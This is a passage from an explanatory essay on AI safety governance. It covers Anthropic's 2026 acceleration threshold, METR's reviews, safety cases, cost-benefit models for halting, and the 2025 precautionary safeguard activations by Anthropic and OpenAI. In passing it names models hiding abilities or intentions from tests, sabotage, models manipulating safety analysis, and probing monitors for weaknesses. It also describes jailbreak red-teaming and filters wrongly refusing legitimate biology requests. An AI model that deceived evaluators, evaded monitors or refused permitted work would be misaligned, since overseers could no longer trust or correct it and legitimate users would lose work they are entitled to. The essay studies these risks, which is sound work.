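Ord's objection applies to the evidence the public can see. Rodriguez also reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in reply that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the evidence Anthropic redacted had made it take the estimate more seriously. But outsiders can't judge how much that evidence should count, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of what METR found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations even for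 those with full access.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This is a reasonable concern, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was studying. But the redactions mean the public must rely on METR's judgement for one of the most important safety findings of the year.

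#### Meeting the threshold on expectation

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that the determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The statements are compatible because the system card concerned one model and the filing concerned the pace of the company's research.

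The case for acting on expected acceleration is strong here because benchmarks can reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. If the company had waited for a clear trend, it might have handed much of its research to AI before any rule took effect.

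This approach gives outsiders very little to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. The determination made Anthropic's own rules stricter, so there is less reason to suspect that it was self-serving. But a company could use equally private forecasts to argue that it would not cross a threshold.

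#### What the determination triggered

The determination activated the plans that Anthropic attaches to the threshold, such as security research, logging of critical development work and published findings, but it did not trigger an automatic halt. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

Two stronger provisions might apply, but neither clearly does. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Both provisions apply to individual models, and a determination about the expected pace of progress does not establish which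 model, if any, they cover.

Later in November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next pretraining run. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, before the determination. The delay is therefore poor evidence that crossing the threshold changes what the company does.

### Testing safeguards by attacking them

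For safeguards, the most direct evidence comes from people trying to defeat them. Suppose that red-teamers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. The filter could still have a small failure rate that the testers were lucky not to encounter. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

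(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

The test therefore supports a claim that the filter fails less than about 1% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

A 1% failure rate can be a serious weakness in a filter, because someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Monitoring can reduce that chance if the company bans people after a few suspicious requests, which is one reason to test a filter together with the other safeguards.

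The calculation also assumes that all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that future attackers will resemble the testers. Real attackers violate all of these assumptions because they learn from each failure, target the weakest part of the system and share what works. If one person finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any request, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate for everyone then jumps from near zero to nearly 100%, and nobody can predict from the earlier tests when that might happen.

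The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts are variations on only 10 methods, and all variations of a method succeed or fail together, the company has effectively run 10 tests. The 95% upper bound is then about 26%. A company that reports only the number of attempts leaves out other information readers need, such as how many different methods the testers used, how skilled they were and how much time they had.

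Similar problems affect safeguards meant to detect harmful actions by the model itself. METR (2025) was still developing methods to measure how well automated monitors work, and hoped to learn how their effectiveness changes with scale. A model with information about how a monitor works could search for the monitor's weaknesses much as a human attacker would.

### Security rated against named attackers

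Companies cannot establish a useful failure rate for their defenses against the theft of model weights in the same way. A state may attempt a major theft only once, and a company can't hire an intelligence service to test its defenses 300 times. RAND's scale instead rates security by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should be able to stop | Approximate resources of the attack |
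|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals seeking easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

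A company can compare the level it has reached with the attackers it is worried about. Level 3 might be adequate if the main concern is a criminal gang stealing a model to sell, but not if a hostile state wants the model for a weapons programme. The rating is still a judgement, because staff can check that particular controls are in place and hire people to attack them, but neither shows how well the system would withstand a thousand specialists working for years.

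Naming the attackers a security standard must stop also makes it easier for readers to see whom it leaves out and to dispute the reasoning. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Level 3 of its own security scale had to stop. It reasoned that the relevant weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this.

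The level of security required can also depend on politics. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's Level 4 for its most dangerous thresholds, but would adjust this to match the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible system of safety rules. If every state capable of stealing the weights followed such rules, a developer would not have to defend against those states. Defences that were sufficient could therefore become inadequate even if the model did not change.

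### Safety cases

A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence into one argument. The developer starts with a claim, for example that using a model internally will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. It divides that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they support the original claim.

Anthropic's August Risk Report has this form. In the part on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, Anthropic sets out eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these judgements were wrong. A critic can accept some of the claims and dispute others, which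 is hard to do when a company only declares a model safe.

This layered structure is most valuable when the layers fail independently. If a model could hide both its abilities and its intentions from the same tests, two of the claims might fail together. Anthropic also has to argue that it has considered all the important ways harm could happen, and no test can fully establish that.

Developers need different kinds of safety arguments as models improve. Anthropic expects that early safety cases about sabotage can be fairly simple and rely on models being unable to carry it out. Once that inability is in doubt, the developer needs evidence that its controls would catch sabotage or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends a very high standard of evidence, because AI systems may by then produce much of the analysis and be able to manipulate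 it. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Outside review can reveal whether the evidence supports the claim. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence about the model, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

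A company may be right that its model is safe without having shown it. When its safeguards are unproven, a rule that requires a good argument should make the company wait or find better evidence. If it continues without that evidence, even a company that happens to be right this time will have no way to tell when it is wrong.

A safety case should also state where it stops applying. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early example. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would also be true of future models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument.

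### Who has to prove what

If a company continues on schedule by default, anyone who wants to interrupt it has to show that the model is dangerous. Under precautionary activation, the developer must either show that the model is below the threshold or apply the safeguards, though some doubt may remain about how well those safeguards work. Under a halt, the developer may resume only after showing that the model is less dangerous than it feared or that the safeguards are adequate.

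Real policies often divide the burden of proof. OpenAI's rules for the High level favour carrying on when the danger is uncertain, but delaying release when the safeguards are uncertain. Anthropic recommends that all developers make strong arguments for safety, but its own current rules let it continue if it judges that the benefits justify the risks.

The main objection to putting the whole burden of proof on developers is that no complete proof of safety is available, so a company that had to prove nothing could go wrong could never end a halt. Attackers adapt, and models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic gives both reasons for refusing to guarantee that its protections will always meet its own recommendations.

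This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but it also applies to proof of danger. Complete proof that a model could cause a catastrophe may not exist until one happens, so a company that waits for such proof before stopping may never stop. A workable standard would require a limited claim that evidence can support. The company in the opening example might have to show that skilled attackers, using many different methods for a stated number of hours, could not get useful weapons advice through its product, and that its security would probably stop a criminal syndicate. It would also have to say what would reopen the question, such as a new universal jailbreak, a more capable version of the model or a credible threat from a state.

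## Weighing the three options against each other

Once the company in the opening example has rough estimates of how dangerous its model is and how well its safeguards work, it can compare the expected loss from each option by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The calculation is crude, but it shows how good safeguards must be for precautions to be better than a halt.

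### A comparison for one company

The company needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- H is the expected harm if the model is dangerous and the company does nothing.
- e is the share of that harm that the safeguards remove.
- c is the cost of the safeguards, including legitimate requests that the filters block.
- B is the benefit lost by halting.
- s is the expected harm still possible during a halt, for example from theft of the weights.

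| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue on schedule | pH |
| Activate precautions | pH(1 − e) + c |
| Halt | B + s |

The following numbers are invented. Let H = 100, c = 1, B = 5 and s = 0.5, so that halting costs 5.5. If the chance of danger is 0.3%, continuing costs only 0.3. Safeguards that remove 90% of the harm would bring the total to 1.03, because the company would be paying 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.27. Continuing is cheapest. (In practice s would also shrink as danger became less likely, but halting would still cost at least 5.)

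At a 30% chance of danger, the expected loss is 30 from continuing and 5.5 from halting. With precautions it is 4 if they remove 90% of the harm, but halting becomes the best option once e, the fraction of harm removed, falls below 0.85. If the company believes its filters remove 90% of the harm but they remove only 70%, it will choose precautions expecting a loss of 4, when the true figure is 10.

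The table shows the cheapest option at other values of e.

| Share of harm removed (e) | Continue if p is | Activate precautions if p is | Halt if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 1.1% | 1.1% to 45% | above 45% |
| 0.5 | below 2% | 2% to 9% | above 9% |
| 0.2 | below 5% | 5% to 5.6% | above 5.6% |
| 0.1 | below 5.5% | never | above 5.5% |

With weak safeguards, precautions are hardly ever the best choice. They can be best only if e is greater than c ÷ (B + s), which is about 18% here. A company with poor filters is in effect choosing between continuing and halting, even if it describes its plan as precautionary.

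B should cover only the delay being considered. A three-month halt postpones a model's benefits by three months, so a company that enters the model's whole value as B will greatly overstate the loss from halting.

### The value of testing first

So far e has been a single number, but a company with untested safeguards faces a range of possible values. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the safeguards remove 95% of the harm and a 20% chance that they remove only 20%, for an average of 80%. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is then 7 with precautions and 5.5 with halting, so halting is better.

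Now suppose the company can find out which kind of safeguards it has before deciding. If they are strong, it activates them at a cost of 2.5. If they are weak, it halts at a cost of 5.5:

0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.1

A perfect test lowers the expected loss from 5.5 to 3.1, so it is worth up to 2.4. The gain comes entirely from cases where the company learns it doesn't need to halt.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test passes 90% of strong safeguards but also 20% of weak ones, the expected loss is about 4.1 and the test is worth about 1.4. Delay also makes a test less valuable. If a perfect test takes half the period and the company halts while it waits, its value drops from 2.4 to 1.2, assuming that losses build up evenly.

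A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. At p = 0.003, the company would continue whether its safeguards were strong or weak, so it has no reason to test them. At p = 0.3, a perfect test of the model's danger would be worth about 3.9, even more than a perfect test of the safeguards, because 70% of the time it would show that the company could continue without safeguards or a halt. Such a test may take much longer, as Anthropic found in biology.

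In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) models repeated testing of an advanced system whose initial chance of causing catastrophe could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. In this model, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing works better than any fixed launch date. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Bostrom adds that the tests' value depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their plans.

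### Harm that cannot be undone

Waiting to release a model has extra value because new evidence may arrive while the company can still act on it. A company that waits can still release the model next month, but once it releases the weights publicly, it can never get them back. A single-period comparison misses this value because it treats reversible and irreversible harm the same.

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem for a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The damage also grows with the technology's power. A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss:

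immediate gain > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector is locked in

Here μ is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The numerical example starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% a year and η at 50%, so a sector using the technology has about a 0.5% chance per year of becoming locked into a disaster. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. After 20 such years, μ is about 8% and the yearly chance of lock-in is about 0.2%.

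The best path is therefore to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. When the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay matters less when the future benefits are so large.

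These timescales don't transfer directly to a three-month decision about one model. Acemoglu and Lensman chose illustrative parameters and assumed that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, the case for delay is weaker. Gans (2024) found that such learning generally favours faster adoption, especially when society can reverse the adoption. For an AI company, this supports a small, reversible release to trusted users more than a full launch.

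*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Of the rules considered, this one gives the best guaranteed result across the ways the company might learn and the preferences it might have. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so because waiting might reveal bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. The result assumes that the regulator can calculate the best path from its own information, which requires some of the same probabilities that are hard to estimate for AI.

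### Probabilities that nobody can measure well

Suppose the company's staff agree that p is either 0.3% or ten times that, 3%, but cannot say which. With safeguards that remove 90% of the harm, the costs are:

| | p = 0.3% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.3 | 3 |
| Activate precautions | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| Halt | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the staff can estimate the probability that p is 3%, they can use it to average the two columns. Precautions then have the lower expected loss once that probability exceeds about 30%. If the staff can't estimate it, they can compare the two possible mistakes. Taking unnecessary precautions adds 0.73 to the expected loss, while wrongly continuing adds 1.7. A company that wants to limit its largest possible mistake would therefore activate precautions, without having to decide which estimate is right.

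The result still depends on the range of possibilities considered. If someone includes a 60% chance of danger, the largest mistake from precautions becomes 1.5 and the largest from halting is 5.2, so precautions are still the better choice. But if that person also thinks the safeguards might remove only half the harm, precautions could lead to a loss of 31 at p = 60%, and halting becomes the option with the smallest maximum mistake. A team could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing which possibilities to take seriously.

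A small change to a single estimate can also reverse the ranking. At p = 2%, the expected loss is 1.2 with precautions and 2 from continuing. At p = 1%, continuing has the slightly lower expected loss. Few experts could justify choosing one of these figures over the other, so a company under pressure to launch could easily justify continuing by choosing 1%. Writing down p and e before calculating the result would make this harder, as would asking outsiders for their own estimates.

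### When one term swamps the rest

If H rises from 100 to one million and everything else stays the same, halting has a lower expected loss than continuing once p exceeds about one in 180,000. No test could show that a new model is safer than that. A company that treated human extinction as an almost unlimited loss would therefore have to halt every time, if the expected loss from halting really stayed at 5.5.

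The severity of a possible catastrophe probably would not settle the choice in favor of halting. Someone could still steal the weights during a halt, so the expected harm of halting also rises with the severity of the catastrophe. The company would have to compare the chance of catastrophe under each option, and halting might not have the lowest.

The benefits may also be enormous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much risk of human extinction society should accept for much faster economic growth. In the simpler of its two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. That value starts at about 6 in the United States. With a 1% yearly risk, the ratio is 10, so some use of AI is worthwhile. With a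 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should stop immediately.

How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists represent this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. At γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

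In the second model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk at γ = 2 or 3, because people can only gain so much from being richer. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. The acceptable risk is even more sensitive to the assumptions when society gives more weight to the future. In that case, with infinite consumption and γ = 3, it rises from 0.9% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged to 91% if AI halves it.

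These figures are a poor guide to a safe level of risk. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration and left out both spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction much worse. The models are more useful for showing how much the answer depends on assumptions about growth, health and the future. A company that claims the benefits justify the risk should have to say which of these assumptions it is using.

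A simple calculation by Bostrom shows how large benefits can favor launching an AI system despite a very high risk. If people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligent AI would extend that to 1,400, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%. The calculation counts only people alive today, treats every extra year as equally valuable, and compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, a short pause after the system is ready is often best, because safety researchers can learn quickly once they have the real system to study.

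In most cases, a company considering a training halt has to weigh the benefits lost during the halt against the reduction in risk it could achieve in that time. If the halt would last three months, the company cannot justify refusing it by pointing to everything AI might one day do for medicine.

### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The best option depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose p is 30%, the safeguards remove half the harm, and the company would suffer a tenth of any harm. For society, precautions cost 16 and halting costs 5.5. For the company, precautions cost 2.5 and halting costs about 5. The company would therefore continue with weak safeguards even though the same evidence shows that society would be better off if it halted.

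Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too early and too quickly. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first, because the uses that would harm society most may not harm the firm. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could damage a democracy while increasing a social media platform's profits.

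Self-interest can lead decision-makers to take risks even when the catastrophe would kill them too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques may therefore not reduce the total risk if they lead such people to launch sooner.

Members of the public also have different interests. Older and seriously ill people have more to gain from medical breakthroughs arriving soon, and less to lose if a launch goes wrong, than healthy young people do. In Jones's first model, poorer people also have more reason to gamble on rapid growth. Adding everyone's gains and losses together hides these conflicts and whether the people exposed to the risk agreed to it.

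### Ceilings, precautionary rules and capability thresholds

A company can avoid making the full comparison each time by adopting a rule in advance, such as a ceiling on risk. If the ceiling were a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company with p = 0.3 and e = 0.9 would have to halt, even though precautions have the lowest expected cost, because they would leave a 3% chance. To continue, it would need safeguards that remove almost 97% of the risk.

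Other industries already use such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed examples from several of them:

- In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.
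- The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000.

The Dutch limit falls much faster than the number of deaths rises, so it is stricter about large disasters than an ordinary expected-cost comparison. The British limits leave a middle zone in which operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. With a single ceiling, a company already under the limit has no reason to adopt even a cheap safeguard.

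Setting a ceiling on risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a ceiling gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Estimates are also unreliable because AI has few past accidents to learn from, and because companies know about their models while governments hold much of the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

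A ceiling on monthly risk also needs a time limit, because a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when a regulator promises both a monthly ceiling and a limit on delay without knowing how productive safety research will be. In its scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, and the regulator will accept up to 12 months of delay.

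Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all the company's computing power. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could keep both promises. Spending the first year entirely on safety research works at 69% of the assumed productivity but still leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

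The numbers come from one forecasting group's judgments, and Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule. Still, the conflict is likely to arise with real safeguards. A company that promises to stay below a risk limit cannot also promise an end date for its pause unless it has some evidence of how quickly its safeguards will improve.

A precautionary rule can work with less precise estimates. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the precautionary principle as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm, and cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems as an example. Anthropic's standing rule of precautionary activation in version 2.2 applied the same principle more narrowly.

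The cost of this caution depends on the response. Switching on safeguards at p = 0.003 costs the company in the example 0.73 more than continuing, a small added cost for protection if its estimate might be wrong. Halting costs 5.2 more. A precautionary rule also has to count the harm that delay could cause, or it will treat halting as harmless.

With capability thresholds, a company doesn't have to estimate the chance of catastrophe directly. It is easier to test whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack than to estimate how many people will try one. But capability is only a stand-in for risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only to a few hospitals. A threshold can also become outdated as attackers get better tools or society improves its defences.

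Koessler and colleagues would use the two kinds of threshold together. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the ways a model could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. Staff would mostly use this capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. Outsiders could examine the reasoning behind it, but any error in the risk estimate would carry over into the threshold.

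A company can learn something about p from a capability threshold, but nothing about e. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers add a second check, on the risk that remains after safeguards. The forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges that estimates of risk are still mostly qualitative. The second check is the difficult one for a company with untested filters, and a precise capability threshold does not make it easier.

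Someone also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum says this requires public discussion and cannot be left to technical analysis. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators decide, since companies have weaker incentives to protect outsiders, who would bear much of the harm.

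## Turning on precautions before the danger is confirmed

A company that activates precautions applies a threshold's safeguards before confirming that the model has crossed the threshold, and keeps testing the model while training or release goes ahead. The company can relax the safeguards if the tests later show that the model is below the threshold. If the tests confirm that it has crossed, the safeguards are already in place.

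Turning on precautions before the danger is confirmed makes sense when the company cannot rule out the danger and already has effective safeguards. The burden of using them must also be small compared with the harm they might prevent.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its first release under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

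According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided when it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next top model would launch under Level 3 protections, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold for the weaker Level 2 protections, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the Level 3 protections running before they became necessary and expected to learn from its mistakes with them.

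Most of the tests Anthropic then ran on Opus 4 were "rule-out" tests, on which a low score shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Showing that a model has the ability is harder and usually takes a trial with human participants. In one such trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times as high.

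| Test | How Anthropic read the scores | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out the danger; above 80% indicates it | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Concern begins at 27 of 33 answered as well as experts or better | 17 of 33 |

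Opus 4 passed the planning trial, but the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either side of each average and judged the result too close to rule out the danger.

The other evidence was mixed. One virology score was above the threshold that indicates danger, and the other was in the range that calls for more testing. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessors on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the marking unreliable. Deloitte's staff questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

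None of this proves that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a weak stand-in for real attempts and that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined more broadly whether such tests capture what amateurs could do with a model. These doubts weaken any claim that the model was safe as much as any claim that it was dangerous, and Anthropic's policy required the company to show that it was safe. The policy did not put every new model under stricter safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, raised scores in the planning trial by a factor of only 1.70, and Anthropic kept it under Level 2.

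### The protections Anthropic switched on

Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. It therefore aimed its deployment safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which could allow such sustained help, and did not try to block every isolated fact.

The main safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of language models that read each request, and each answer as the main model writes it, and stop the exchange if they detect prohibited content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Slower and more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards. Outside firms searched forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

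Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees needed a second person's approval to access them, and company devices blocked software not on an approved list. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are so large that, with a low enough limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which would give the security team a chance to notice. This control was still preliminary at launch. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% that the Level 3 standard anticipated.

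### How well the filters worked

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from several tests of its filters. The new filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that staff made by rewriting 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. They also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that bounty hunters had used successfully against an early version. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1% of those same attacks.

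These figures cover attacks that Anthropic already knew about. Evidence on new attacks came mostly from a public contest against earlier filters, which guarded against chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Anthropic warned that the filters it deployed might be weaker, because they were smaller models tuned to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

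A successful jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. Anthropic divided 24 novices into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. Those using a jailbreak on a protected model did no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unprotected model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might degrade answers less.

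Anthropic expected the filters to fail some of the time. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An attacker who needed 30 days of help, and could get it only on those days, would take 150 to 300 days and have to search repeatedly for new jailbreaks. That is a serious obstacle, but much less of one if a single long session could produce a usable plan, which Anthropic considered less likely but could not exclude.

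Whether this was enough depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company took this to mean placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and said it could not reliably quantify the remaining risk. That reading is defensible, since no filter stops everything, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

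### The cost in refused requests

For Opus 4, Anthropic said it expected false positives, meaning legitimate requests that the filters wrongly block, to affect only a narrow range of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had tested a research version of the filters. With them, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. By January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a version that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 2,000, and used far less computing power.

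The average rate of wrongful blocking across all traffic doesn't show which users are blocked most. When Anthropic retrained its filters to stop newly found jailbreaks, successful attacks in a test fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocking on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most customers would never notice such a filter, but it might block a biologist every day. Exemptions for vetted researchers are therefore very important, because without them the filter would also hinder people who work on vaccines.

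Even so, the cost was small beside the possible harm, and the case for activation was strong on the evidence Anthropic had.

### OpenAI's decision two months later

In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejects waiting for a biological incident before deciding on safeguards. Early versions of the safeguards were already running on o3, a model below the High level.

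On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been close to reaching High, and the new one was slightly more capable. The company reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level, even if none looked important alone.

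The test results fit that description. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Like o3, it failed on the hardest virology questions. Seven outside experts rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but it made mistakes that could set someone with partial training back by months.

Both companies took precautions because they could not exclude the danger. Anthropic followed its standing rule, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a judgement and chose caution. Anthropic also stressed how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond its predecessor, whereas OpenAI considered the combined effect of many small advances. A company that compares each model only with the last one could cross a threshold without ever seeing a worrying jump, and OpenAI's reasoning guards against this.

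OpenAI used a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower one to judge whether an answer was dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower filter caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more real threats. It also had 16 people with relevant doctorates attack the system. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

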